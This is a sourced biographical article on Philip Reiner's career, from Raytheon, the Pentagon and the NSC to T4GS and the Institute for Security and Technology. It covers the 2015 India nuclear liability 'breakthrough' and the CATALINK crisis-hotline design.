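# Philip Reiner: a career from the Pentagon and the National Security Council to the Institute for Security and Technology

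## Education, Raytheon and the Pentagon, to about 2011

Philip Reiner is the chief executive and co-founder of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit that brings technologists and national security policymakers together. He previously worked for the defence contractor Raytheon, as a civil servant in the Pentagon, and on President Obama's National Security Council (NSC) staff, which advises the president on foreign and security policy and coordinates the departments. He also goes by Phil Reiner, as in White House papers from 2015.

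People who follow AI policy are interested in Reiner's career mainly because of his work on what happens when states put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. In a five-minute talk, *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2025), Reiner argued that the United States has used AI in these systems before, but that the newest tools have their own weaknesses and add uncertainty, which in the past has raised the risk of nuclear war. *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (Reiner and Panda, September 2026) discusses all nine nuclear-armed states.

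He draws on his government service when he speaks about this. He opened the 2025 talk by calling himself "a former Pentagon employee". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), he spoke as a former Pentagon and White House official when he explained that Americans think of NC3 as the means of carrying out presidential authority. The details of that service therefore matter, but there is little public evidence about the years before he joined the White House.

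Nearly all of this information comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations he has worked with, written for or spoken to. The oldest is probably The Cipher Brief's *Philip Reiner*, on a national security news site, which lists the White House job as his most recent. ORF's *Philip Reiner*, from an Indian think tank, dates from his time at Technology for Global Security, the Californian nonprofit that became IST in 2020. The other five describe him as IST's chief executive: RSA Conference's *Phil Reiner*, for a cybersecurity conference in June 2022; Singapore International Cyber Week's *Mr Philip Reiner*, for a government event; Tech Policy Press' *Philip Reiner*, a contributor's page; the World Economic Forum's *Philip Reiner*; and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Philip Reiner*. The differences among the seven are small, but speakers usually supply such texts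 themselves, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Biography | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Raytheon | Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Cipher Brief | Comparative Religions, minor in History | International Relations | Absent | Medal only, no post |
| ORF | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| RSA Conference | Comparative Religions | International Relations and Economics | Three units, no duration | Civil servant, no medal |
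| Singapore International Cyber Week | Comparative Religions, minor in History | International Relations and International Economics | Three units, no duration | Post and medal |
| Tech Policy Press | Absent | Absent | Three units, "a number of years" | Post and medal |
| World Economic Forum | Comparative Religions, minor in History | International Relations and International Economics | Three units, "a number of years" | Civil servant, no medal |
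| Institute for Security and Technology | Comparative Religions and History | International Relations and Economics | Three units, "several years" | Civil servant, no medal |

### Education and Raytheon

Reiner earned a bachelor's degree in comparative religions and history, with a focus on East and South Asia, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a master's from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). The Institute for Security and Technology's biography gives history equal standing with comparative religions, while three others list it as a minor. The minor is probably accurate, because it is the more specific description and has the older source. The biographies also differ slightly on whether the name of the master's degree includes economics and whether it is "international". None of the seven biographies gives a year for either degree.

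Neither of Reiner's degrees is technical, which is a little unusual for the head of an organisation that works on cybersecurity and AI. That makes his years at Raytheon more interesting, though the biographies give them only one line. His regional focus continued into his career. The World Economic Forum describes his background as chiefly in India, China and Japan, which fits his Santa Barbara degree better than his White House career, where his first title was Director for Pakistan.

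At Raytheon he worked in Space and Airborne Systems, in three of its business units: electronic warfare, remote sensing and vision systems. Raytheon is now part of the aerospace group RTX, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Phil Jasper*, a biography of its president, lists air and missile defence, advanced sensors and space-based systems among its specialities. The three units belong to the sensor side of that business, broadly speaking:

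- Electronic warfare equipment works on radio and radar signals. A receiver on an aircraft warns the crew that a radar has found them, and a jammer then drowns the radar in noise or feeds it a false picture.
- Remote sensing instruments ride on satellites or aircraft and measure the ground, sea or atmosphere from a distance, often at wavelengths the eye can't see. Weather forecasters use them, and so do intelligence agencies.
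- Vision systems are mostly infrared detectors and the cameras around them. They turn heat into an image, which lets a soldier see at night or a missile follow a hot engine.

The biographies don't give dates for Reiner's time in these units or say what he did there. People in such businesses design hardware, but they also write bids, manage contracts and study foreign markets. Tech Policy Press places both Raytheon and the Pentagon before his NSC posts. Raytheon probably came first, since the biographies generally run backward in time and list it last. It is unclear whether he worked there before or after SAIS. There is no evidence linking Raytheon's satellite sensors to his later interest in nuclear early warning.

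### How the Pentagon's policy office and the NSC staff work

He next worked in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (OSD Policy), the civilian staff that advises the US Secretary of Defense on defence and foreign policy. Its staff write strategy, prepare the secretary for meetings with foreign ministers and generals, and represent the Pentagon in policy disputes with other departments. The under secretary is the secretary's principal adviser on these subjects and has a standing seat on the NSC Deputies' Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dr. Colin Kahl*. Kahl was under secretary from 2021 to 2023 and now sits on an IST committee on AI and nuclear command.

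The under secretary's staff is divided by region and subject. The Department of Defense currently lists deputy assistant secretaries for regions such as Africa, the Middle East, and Europe and NATO, and for subjects such as nuclear policy, space and irregular warfare. These divisions change over time. In 2008 the deputy assistant secretary for Central Asia answered to Congress on Pakistan. By about 2011 the title covered Afghanistan, Pakistan and Central Asia, and it still did when Christine Abizaid took the post in December 2014, according to the Department of War's *Christine S. Abizaid*.

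A country desk sits under one of these deputies. According to the Department of Defense's *Dr. Peter R. Lavoy*, a biography from about 2011 of a senior official in the Asia office, the office advises on strategy towards the region's governments and armed forces. It also oversees security cooperation, including Foreign Military Sales, through which the US government sells arms to other governments. A desk combines the same kinds of work for one country. FDD's *Siddharth Iyer* describes a Pentagon country director for Pakistan from 2011 to 2013 who drew up and carried out defence policy for that country and managed a multi-billion-dollar portfolio of military assistance.

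Pakistan alone created a great deal of work for the Pentagon. It was the first country Reiner handled at the White House, though that does not establish that he worked on it at the Pentagon. The largest item of Pentagon business with Pakistan was Coalition Support Funds, which repaid partners for the costs of supporting American military operations. In 2008, GAO, the audit office of Congress, put the repayments to Pakistan at about $5.56 billion, or 81 percent of the money paid to the 27 partners. GAO asked how consistently the Pentagon applied its own rules when it checked Pakistan's claims, and Wilkes (2008) explained the checking process to Congress that June in *Testimony to the House Oversight and Government Reform Subcommittee*.

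In 2009 Congress also created two funds to build up Pakistan's ability to fight insurgents, one in the Defense Department's budget and one in the State Department's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan* (2011). Including the repayments, Pakistan received $4.5 billion for fiscal year 2010, more than any country except Afghanistan. The law made some security aid conditional on a formal certification, and the conditions caused constant disputes. In April 2010 Michele Flournoy, the head of OSD Policy, argued before Congress for long-term counterinsurgency funding and called the partnership vital but complex, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Must Help Pakistan Beat Insurgency, Officials Say* (2010). Desk staff do much of the preparation for that kind of hearing.

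The NSC staff is far smaller, and its layers are simpler. A director handles one country or topic and reports to a senior director, who runs the desk for a whole region or subject and answers to the national security adviser and the president. When Peter Lavoy became senior director for South Asia in March 2015, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he would advise Obama and the national security adviser, Susan Rice, on eight countries from Afghanistan to the Maldives, and coordinate policy towards them across the departments. This coordination is the main difference from a Pentagon desk. A Pentagon official works out the Defense Department's position, while an NSC director has to get Defense, State and the intelligence agencies to agree on a common one, or at least to define their disagreement clearly enough for senior officials to settle it.

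Officials often move between the Pentagon and the NSC staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kristina Obecny* describes a career OSD Policy civilian who served as NSC director for India from November 2023 to April 2025 on "detail", a loan from the home department. Joshua White, who had been a South Asia adviser at the Pentagon, joined the NSC staff when Lavoy ran the South Asia desk, according to a Stimson Center announcement. Abizaid moved from the NSC staff to the Pentagon. Reiner's move from OSD Policy to an NSC directorship was therefore ordinary. It is not public whether he went on detail or changed employers.

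### Reiner's Pentagon post and medal

Reiner worked in OSD Policy as a civil servant and received the Office of the Secretary of Defense Medal for Exceptional Civilian Service. The public record does not include his rank, his office within OSD Policy, his portfolio or his starting date.

*Philip Reiner*, a page on the profile aggregator me.sh, gives more specific titles for his Pentagon and Raytheon jobs, but it cites no source for them, and none of the seven biographies repeats them. It also loosely describes him as NSC director for Afghanistan and Pakistan, while The Cipher Brief, Tech Policy Press and ORF all give his title as Director for Pakistan. The page is too weak a source for assigning him to a particular Pentagon desk.

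The medal is evidently the OSD Exceptional Civilian Service Award under a slightly different name. The Department of Defense's *Incentive and Honorary Awards Program* (2018) ranks that award as the highest that the Office of the Secretary of Defense gives its career civilian employees, not counting the separate class of awards from the secretary. Candidates must have distinguished themselves by exceptional service and have at least three years of substantial and continuous service in the office. The head of the recipient's organisation normally approves the award. A repeat recipient gets another medal set with a bronze, silver or gold palm.

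The award is for career staff, which fits the description of Reiner as a civil servant and makes it unlikely that he was a political appointee. If the three-year minimum in the 2018 rules already applied, he must have joined the office by about 2008. But those rules replaced a 1999 set that was in force at the time, and the minimum may have been different then.

The medal alone does not show what Reiner did to earn it. Under the 2018 rules, each approved award comes with a written citation, and the Pentagon's awards staff keep a copy. If the earlier practice was similar, a short official statement of his achievements in OSD Policy may be on file, but none of his biographies quotes one. Singapore International Cyber Week and Tech Policy Press link the medal to his OSD Policy years, but neither gives the year he received it.

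Reiner's departure from the Pentagon is easier to date than his arrival. He left for the White House by early 2012 at the latest, and more likely in 2011. According to The Cipher Brief, he spent three years on the NSC staff before becoming senior director for South Asia, and Lavoy held that job from March 2015.

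## On the National Security Council staff, about 2011 to 2015

Reiner held three posts on the NSC staff, first as Director for Pakistan, then as Senior Advisor for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and finally as Senior Director for South Asia. Nearly all of his known public statements as an official come from less than two weeks in that last post, around President Obama's visit to India in January 2015. The most important concerned the sale of American nuclear reactors to India, and it turned out not to be very accurate.

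### From the Pakistan desk to senior director

The American Foreign Policy Council's *Asian Security Program Briefing* (2016), a notice of a talk he gave to congressional staff, dates his time as senior director to 2014 and 2015. That fits his probable arrival at the White House in 2011. The months of his three appointments are not public, and neither is the year he moved from the first post to the second.

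In those years the NSC staff had a separate directorate for Afghanistan and Pakistan. An archival catalogue entry, SNAC's *Records of the National Security Council Afghanistan and Pakistan Directorate*, dates the directorate's records to 2009–2017 and lists files from Douglas Lute, the retired general who coordinated policy on the two countries until 2013. Reiner's first two titles match the directorate's responsibilities, so he probably worked there, though the entry does not mention him. Relations with Pakistan were bad in this period. American forces killed Osama bin Laden there in May 2011 without warning the Pakistani government. That November a NATO air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers, after which Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for about seven months. There is no public account of Reiner's part in these events.

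His titles also suggest that he was new to India policy. If he took over the South Asia desk in 2014, he had been responsible for India for at most about a year when Obama flew to New Delhi.

It is not clear whom Reiner followed as senior director. According to New America's *Anish Goel*, Goel worked on the NSC staff from 2008 to 2011, first as director and then as senior director for South Asia, and led the preparations for Obama's first trip to India in November 2010. That leaves a gap of about three years before Reiner became senior director. Peter Lavoy followed Reiner. SNAC's *Lavoy, Peter* names Robin Fontes, an army general, as Lavoy's successor, and the National War College Alumni Association's *BG Robin L. Fontes, Class of 2007* (2017) reported her assignment in February 2017.

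### Obama's visit to India in January 2015

Narendra Modi became India's prime minister in May 2014 and visited Washington that September. The White House briefed reporters on a call before the visit. The transcript, *Background Briefing via Conference Call on Upcoming Visit of the Prime Minister*, identifies the two speakers only as senior administration officials. Reiner would have been a natural choice for the call if he already had the job, but that isn't enough to attribute any of the remarks to him.

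Modi then invited Obama to be chief guest at India's Republic Day parade on 26 January 2015. Obama would be the first American president to do so, and the first to visit India twice while in office. On the eve of the trip, Reiner gave an interview to the news agency PTI, which NDTV published as *Barack Obama Visit to 'Elevate' India-US Relationship* (2015). He called the trip potentially "game changing" and said White House staff had been told to use the symbolic invitation to get something substantive. He expected progress on defence and security, clean energy and climate, and nuclear cooperation. He said the leaders' meeting in September had reinvigorated both bureaucracies, and that senior officials were now clearing away old obstacles.

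A presidential visit gives departments a deadline for settling disputes that they could otherwise leave open for years. Ben Rhodes, the deputy national security adviser, made a similar point to reporters in New Delhi when he explained how the two leaders had pushed their governments to act.

The White House (2015) published a photograph of Reiner in a meeting with President Obama aboard Air Force One on 25 January. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, and John Podesta, a counsellor to the president, were also in the meeting. The caption doesn't give its subject, but the photograph is still good evidence of Reiner's access, since former officials often claim in their biographies to have advised a president and can rarely point to a specific occasion.

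On 3 February, back in Washington, he held a roundtable with journalists from South Asian news outlets. He said that relations had been "a bit adrift" a year earlier. He mainly argued that the two governments had now "institutionalised" their cooperation, so that a dispute over one subject would not disrupt the rest. During the visit, for example, they had widened their annual Strategic Dialogue to cover commerce. Oneindia's *India-US ties poised for take-off after Obama's game-changing trip* reports that he listed the Commerce Department, the Treasury, NASA, the FBI and others as working on India together at a senior level.

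Reiner named intellectual property and India's local content rules, which require companies to buy or make a share of their goods in India, as disputes that still needed work. He also predicted a policy crisis within months. These cautions were sensible, but they fit poorly with his remark at the same roundtable that the momentum "really cannot be reversed". When a reporter suggested that Obama's closing speech, which had called for religious tolerance in India, was a parting shot at his hosts, Reiner disagreed and said it was about democratic values both countries share.

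### The civil nuclear "breakthrough"

Much of the roundtable was about the nuclear agreement, which the United States and India had negotiated between 2005 and 2008. It opened nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American companies hoped to sell reactors there. In 2010 India's parliament passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, and those sales stalled.

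The usual international rule is that the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident, up to a cap, and the companies that supplied the equipment pay nothing. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability both follow this rule. The Indian act made the operator liable regardless of fault, which is normal, but it left two routes by which the cost might reach a supplier:

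- Section 17(b) gave the operator a "right of recourse". After compensating the victims, the operator could recover money from a supplier whose actions had caused the accident, for example by delivering defective equipment.
- Section 46 kept other Indian laws in force alongside the act. Some lawyers took this to mean that victims could sue suppliers directly under the ordinary law of negligence.

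A company selling pumps or valves for a reactor would therefore carry a risk far larger than the value of its contract for decades. Foreign suppliers considered that commercially unviable, according to CSIS.

In a separate dispute, Washington wanted to track the nuclear material that entered India, and Delhi objected on grounds of sovereignty.

Rhodes explained the solution to both problems on 26 January, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, et al* (2015). India would share information about its nuclear material under an administrative arrangement between the two governments. On liability, it would create an insurance pool and put its own money into it. Several insurers combine their capacity in such a pool because an accident could bankrupt any one of them. Companies pay a premium, and if an operator later brings a claim against a supplier, the pool covers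 it up to a limit, so the supplier has a known annual cost instead of an open-ended legal risk.

At the roundtable Reiner called this a massive breakthrough. *What Obama achieved in India*, Haniffa's (2015) report for the Indian news site Rediff, quotes him as saying, "At a policy level, there are no further impediments." He said the governments had removed the ambiguity holding companies back, and that investment decisions were now up to the companies. He conceded that a few steps remained, including a conference on how to build the insurance pool. Rhodes had taken the same line eight days earlier, so this was the administration's position.

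Problems with it appeared within days. India had not yet published the details when Reiner spoke. Its Ministry of External Affairs did so on 8 February in *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act* (2015), which announced that commercial negotiations could now begin. The ministry also said that, in its view, victims could not use Section 46 to sue suppliers, an answer that CLPR, an Indian legal research centre, called "particularly disturbing". The ministry's reading did not bind the courts, so suppliers could not fully rely on it. Suppliers were also worried about more than ambiguity, and the governments had not changed Section 17(b), which was fairly plain as written.

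### What became of the nuclear deal

CSIS concludes that the insurance pool won little support because companies disliked its cost and remained exposed to liability anyway. In 2016 India joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, whose members jointly fund compensation after an accident, according to *SHANTI Act*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. This didn't settle the liability question for suppliers either. When Modi visited Washington in February 2025, ten years after the "breakthrough", India was still promising to "address the issue of civil liability", according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

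The 2015 understanding does not seem to have led to a contract for an American reactor. Rhodes said Westinghouse and General Electric had both welcomed it at the time. Almost eleven years later, The Asia Group, a consultancy, named the same two companies among those that might benefit from a new law.

That law is the SHANTI Act, short for Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India. It went through parliament in under a week and received the president's assent on 20 December 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* (2025). It repealed the 2010 act. Operators no longer have an automatic right to recover money from suppliers for defective equipment and can do so only if their contract expressly allows it. An operator's liability is capped at about $12 million to about $360 million, rising with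 the size of the plant, and the Indian government is liable for compensation above the cap. The act also ended the government's monopoly on generating nuclear power, according to Sharma (2026) in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*.

In May 2026 Maria Korsnick, the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, said that the act resolved a two-decade impasse over liability, according to New Kerala's *SHANTI Act Opens Door for New Day in India-US Nuclear Ties* (2026). If she is right, the 2015 understanding that Reiner defended had not resolved it. The change was still incomplete in August 2026, when the rules for carrying out the act were in draft, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026).

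In fairness to Reiner, he never promised contracts, and only India's parliament could remove the remaining obstacle. The 2010 provisions also had support in India. According to an opinion article in The South First, the BJP, now Modi's governing party, joined the left in 2010 in opposing efforts to weaken them. Other factors besides liability probably helped keep American reactors out. Alvira (2026), in *India's Nuclear Recalibration*, also blames missed targets and delays for a sector that supplies only about 3 percent of India's electricity. Cost is another problem, since CSIS puts nuclear power in India at about 6 rupees per kilowatt-hour, against 3.1 to 3.5 for recent solar projects with storage.

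Still, a liability statute is policy in the ordinary sense. "No further impediments" was an overstatement, and the companies whose decisions Reiner was discussing evidently disagreed.

### Defence projects

Reiner's other example of tangible progress was the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative, under which the two countries look for weapons and equipment to develop and build together. The visit produced four small "pathfinder" projects meant to test whether this could work. AIN (2015), an aviation news service, names the Raven, a small surveillance drone, and cargo modules that let a C-130J transport aircraft carry disaster-relief equipment. The other two were protective gear against chemical and biological hazards and a mobile hybrid power source. Oneindia describes the four as ranging from aircraft carriers to jet engines, but it seems to confuse them with separate joint working groups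 on those technologies.

The journalists asked whether such projects were really high-tech. Reiner insisted that they were, though that is hard to accept of a hand-launched drone. His better argument was that joint projects would help the two countries learn to make their procurement systems work together. "So maybe you don't start with the F-35," he said, meaning the most advanced American fighter, and he suggested that a joint task force on jet engines was a reasonable start.

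The two governments also renewed their defence framework agreement for ten years. The agreement covers exercises, exchanges and arms cooperation, and is broader than the technology initiative. Reiner counted the renewal among the visit's concrete results.

### China and Pakistan

Obama and Modi also agreed on a joint strategic vision for the Asia-Pacific and the Indian Ocean. Many observers read it as aimed at China, but Reiner said at the roundtable that the partnership was "not necessarily to counterweight anyone" and that neither country wanted to contain China. Haniffa (2015) reports in *US won't use India to contain China* that Reiner also dismissed a *New York Times* story that China had been the first thing Obama and Modi discussed. Reiner said they had begun with the strategic vision and a second document, the Delhi declaration, and that China was one element of a conversation about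 the region.

The denial is narrower than it appears. Rhodes had said in New Delhi that the leaders discussed strategic issues at their first working lunch, including relations with China, and that the Asia-Pacific was an important topic. Reiner said the aim was to uphold rules that would prevent conflict and "perceived bullying", and China was the obvious country to have in mind. An official in his position could hardly have said more. Reiner also cited the Indian foreign minister's trip to Beijing that same week as evidence that the partnership was not exclusive.

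Pakistan was the country he knew best from his earlier posts. Indian and Pakistani troops had recently been clashing along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and Reiner said the United States encouraged the two governments to resume talks. He pointed to small gestures that might help. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had sent Modi a letter for Republic Day, and Indians had observed two minutes of silence after militants killed more than 140 people, mostly children, at a school in Peshawar in December 2014. Pakistan Today quotes him as saying American relations with the two countries were "not zero-sum".

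He also had to answer Pakistani commentators who feared that the nuclear deal would upset strategic stability, the balance that discourages either side from using nuclear weapons first. Reiner replied that the agreement was years old, that the visit had only made it workable, and that it had done no harm so far. This did not really answer a common Pakistani argument, that importing fuel for its power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons. The agreement's age did not address that concern because the 2008 deal was what had allowed India to import nuclear fuel, as CSIS notes.

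### Departure

Reiner left the post soon afterwards. SiliconIndia's *Obama Brings New Leadership At White House For South Asia* reported Lavoy's appointment on 30 March 2015, eight weeks after the roundtable, but the White House did not say when he would start. According to SNAC, Lavoy's NSC files begin in April 2015, so the handover probably took place around then. Reiner had run the desk for about fifteen months at most, and possibly much less. His reasons for leaving are not public.

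## From Technology for Global Security to the Institute for Security and Technology, 2015 to 2020

After leaving the White House, Reiner went to work in the San Francisco Bay Area. By July 2019 he was running Technology for Global Security (T4GS), which later became IST. It is less clear when he joined T4GS and whether he helped found it. Over these years his focus shifted from South Asia to nuclear command and cybersecurity.

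### Posts in California

Reiner became an affiliate of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). CISAC's notice for his seminar, *India and the United States in the 21st Century*, also describes him as a consultant and as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS post is plausible, but the source is a speaker's biography on Stanford's website, not CNAS's own record. The notice is undated, but it treats Obama's "rebalance to Asia" as current policy, so the seminar probably took place in 2015 or 2016.

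The seminar covered the Obama administration's work with India and the strategic future of the Indo-Pacific, so Reiner was still speaking about his former job. His biography opens with his current roles, and T4GS is not among them.

ORF later listed him as executive director of T4GS, and also as director for advisory work in North America at AETOS Strategy & Advisory and an adviser to a group called Do No Digital Harm. The dates of the last two posts are not public. His CISAC affiliation has lasted longest, and the Institute for Security and Technology still lists it.

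In July 2019 Reiner appeared as T4GS's executive director on *Data and International Security with Philip Reiner* (2019), an episode of Making Data Simple, a podcast hosted by an IBM sales executive. The show notes list encryption, cybersecurity, radiological material and nuclear weapons as topics, but not India or Pakistan.

### Who founded T4GS

T4GS dates from 2015. The IRS made the organization's charitable status effective from 13 October that year, about six months after Reiner left the White House. The IRS letter about that status does not name any founders.

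The organisation introduced itself in a press release in April 2016. Technology for Global Security (2016) credited former cabinet secretaries William Perry and George Shultz as its inspiration, and quoted Devabhaktuni Srikrishna as co-founder. Srikrishna was an engineer who had founded Tropos Networks, a maker of wireless networking equipment. The release does not mention Reiner.

In August 2020, however, the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) called Leslie DeWitt, an adviser to the cryptographer Martin Hellman, a co-founder of T4GS. Its current biography of Reiner calls him the co-founder of IST. T4GS and IST are legally the same organisation, since the tax filing for 2020, which the data site Siviq reproduces, records only a change of name.

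These claims could all be true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), which announced the new name, attributes the founding to "a small group of national security professionals and California-based entrepreneurs" without naming anyone. Reiner fits the description of a national security professional, and Srikrishna that of a California-based entrepreneur. "Co-founder of IST" may also refer to the 2020 relaunch, which Reiner led as chief executive.

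ProPublica's *Institute For Security And Technology*, a summary of the organization's tax filings, first lists Reiner as chief executive for 2019. He earned slightly more that year than in 2020, so he probably worked there for all of 2019.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Chief executive named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $55,050 | $84,286 | No officers listed |
| 2017 | $188,267 | $126,362 | No officers listed |
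| 2018 | $386,886 | $245,751 | No officers listed |
| 2019 | $484,328 | $411,304 | Reiner |
| 2020 | $691,948 | $538,617 | Reiner |

The summaries for 2016 to 2018 list no officers, so Reiner's absence from them doesn't show that he was absent from T4GS. In 2018 T4GS reported only $1,540 in executive pay, against about $102,000 in other wages, so either he wasn't yet in charge or it recorded his pay some other way. The full filings for those years should name the officers and would probably show when he took over. For now, the early documents neither confirm nor contradict IST's description of him as a co-founder.

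### The Nuclear Security Grand Challenge

T4GS's first project was a competition with a planned prize of $1 million. Teams were asked to design a system that would let countries confidentially verify that their nuclear weapons and materials were secure at all times.

This is hard because the evidence that would reassure other countries is also dangerous to share. A full inventory, with the location of every warhead, would show that nothing was missing, but it would also help a thief or an enemy planning an attack. Cryptography offers a partial solution. A country could publish a scrambled inventory that it can't later alter, then unlock single entries when inspectors ask to check them. Inspectors would still need a way to tell whether the original entries were true. The requirement of security "at all times" makes the task harder, because an inspection covers only one day and a permanent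 sensor could leak secrets or send false readings.

The competition was to run from 1 May 2016 to 1 May 2017. Teams could keep their designs private until the deadline, when T4GS would publish them for peer review. Perry, who was secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997, chaired the judges. The others T4GS had confirmed were:

- Martin Hellman, who shared the 2015 Turing Award for inventing public-key cryptography
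- Roger Howsley, head of the World Institute for Nuclear Security
- KR Sridhar, founder of the energy company Bloom Energy
- Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at the University of California, Berkeley

Technology for Global Security (T4GS) took as its models the Pentagon's race for driverless cars and the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard. Governments and companies around the world now use that cipher. T4GS argued that no single nation could match the world's technologists at solving hard security problems and openly verifying the solutions.

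There is no public record of a winner, and T4GS's finances make it very unlikely that it awarded the full prize. It had not yet raised the money when it announced the competition. According to ProPublica, it received about $253,000 in contributions over 2016 and 2017 and spent about $211,000 in total. Its spending in 2018 was also far below $1 million. A sponsor could have paid a winner directly, but the competition more likely failed for lack of money. The 2020 announcement referred to "utter failures" along the way without identifying them.

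### The Stanford workshops and the trouble with hotlines

T4GS had more success with expert workshops, which cost far less. In October 2018 it brought former officials and technology executives together to discuss whether social media could set off a nuclear war, for example by influencing leaders during a false alarm. In January 2019 it held a larger meeting at Stanford on nuclear command systems (NC3) with the Nautilus Institute, a California research group, and Perry's Preventive Defense Project.

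The January meeting drew on more than 30 papers and presentations. It focused mainly on how different countries' NC3 systems affect one another, since one state's preparations can trigger another's warning systems. The participants concluded that some of these systems would fail under stress, and that a failure could lead to nuclear war.

At the meeting, Eric Grosse, a former head of security and privacy engineering at Google, proposed a very simple, very secure text link between leaders as a remedy. Participants at a third workshop, at Stanford in October 2019, developed this into a design called CATALINK, from "cataclysm" and "link". The workshop led to the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), which T4GS and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security co-wrote.

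Existing hotlines already connect some rival governments. The organisers thought them inadequate for several reasons:

- **They may not survive.** Most run between fixed points. Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, pointed out in 1987 that the Washington–Moscow line could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared the other's capital.
- **Armed forces plan to attack communications early.** Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist, told the October workshop that such plans ignore how the loss of communications might escalate a war.
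- **Nobody can fully check the equipment.** Modern devices contain chips and software from many suppliers, and any of them could hide malicious code. A leader might then doubt whether a message was genuine.
- **Some countries have no hotline.** The participants thought a new system might be most valuable to them.

These concerns are reasonable, though the Nautilus Institute concedes that few details of existing nuclear hotlines are public. Outsiders therefore can't judge precisely how badly the hotlines would perform. The participants also concluded that ordinary encrypted apps such as Signal would be good enough for many crises if the mobile networks still worked. The case for CATALINK is strongest when those networks are down or leaders no longer trust them.

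### How CATALINK would work

CATALINK has two parts. The "Puck" is a small, single-purpose computer for writing and reading messages. ROCCS, short for Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System, is the network that carries them. An exchange would go roughly like this:

1. Each government makes its own Pucks from a public design, using a chip factory it trusts.
2. Before any crisis, officials from the participating countries meet in person to exchange secret encryption keys. They also agree on a set of standard messages and translate them in advance.
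3. When a crisis comes, an operator switches on the Puck. The device checks its software layer by layer, starting from a component that nobody can modify. The operator logs in with a password and a physical security key.
4. The operator types a short message. The Puck encrypts it and passes it to a ROCCS relay.
5. ROCCS sends the message by whatever route still works: the internet, satellites, fibre-optic cable or radio. If all of these fail, it can use a mesh network, in which ships or other relays pass the message from one to the next.
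6. The recipient's Puck decrypts the message and only then returns a receipt.

The designers wanted as few components as possible, because every extra part could hide a flaw. They chose RISC-V, an openly published processor architecture, and seL4, an operating system core whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. One participant said, "You send one packet every five years, but it had better get there." Companies usually release software and repair faults as they appear, which doesn't suit a system that leaders hardly ever use.

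CATALINK's encryption uses a secret key shared by both ends, which avoids the public-key methods that quantum computers might one day break. Each sender could also choose its own cipher, so no country would have to rely on an American standard. But the parties have to exchange keys beforehand, so CATALINK could not be used to reach, say, a terrorist group that had acquired radioactive material.

ROCCS would run all the time, though the Pucks would not. Regular traffic would reveal faults before a crisis. It would also stop an eavesdropper from learning that two leaders had started talking, because the flow of encrypted data would look the same every day.

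One weakness of the Puck is its speed. The designers estimated that starting it and writing, sending, translating and reading a message would take about ten minutes, assuming someone was ready at the other end. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so one question and one answer could use up most of the available time. Standard messages would make the exchange much faster, but only in situations that the two governments had foreseen.

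A larger difficulty is that leaders may not want to use CATALINK. The participants noted that calling an adversary can look weak, and that officials won't use an unfamiliar device in an emergency. They recommended regular rehearsals between governments. The recommendation seems right, but it makes CATALINK at least as much a diplomatic project as an engineering one.

### Developers, money and present status

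Grosse had the original idea, and Peter Hayes, the director of the Nautilus Institute, worked on the project from the start. Reiner's organisation ran the workshops with its partners, and he and Hayes discussed the design with Grosse and others on a podcast. The report doesn't separate Reiner's contribution from his staff's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK Technical and Policy Advisors* lists Reiner first, with Hayes, Grosse and Srikrishna. It also includes Ron Minnich, a Google engineer known for open-source firmware, and Subrata Banik, a firmware architect at Intel.

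The plan was ambitious for such a small organisation. The Nautilus Institute estimated that an initial prototype would cost $10 million to $12 million over 12 months, and that the network would need about $10 million more in its second year for field tests with 1,000 relays and a launch with nine to fourteen states. T4GS's total revenue for 2020 was under $700,000. In its tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, it reported spending $34,299 that year on CATALINK and its other nuclear work combined.

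The designers thought non-nuclear countries such as Germany, South Korea and Japan might be the best early supporters, because rivals would distrust a system that came from a large nuclear power. They also considered a governing group of states outside any nuclear alliance, but their examples included Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection. Sweden, another example, has since joined NATO.

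IST still lists CATALINK among its projects, alongside much newer ones on AI. The listing suggests that the work continues in 2026, but it doesn't show that a working network exists. No government is publicly known to rely on CATALINK to replace or supplement its existing hotlines.

### The relaunch in 2020

T4GS became the Institute for Security and Technology on 30 July 2020. In the announcement, the organisation said it was changing mainly because it had grown from a loose set of projects and needed a more permanent structure. It also argued that technologists and policymakers had largely stopped having the discussions they needed, and that COVID-19 had made this more obvious. At the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) launch event on 4 August, the organisers said the change would let them address a broader range of problems.

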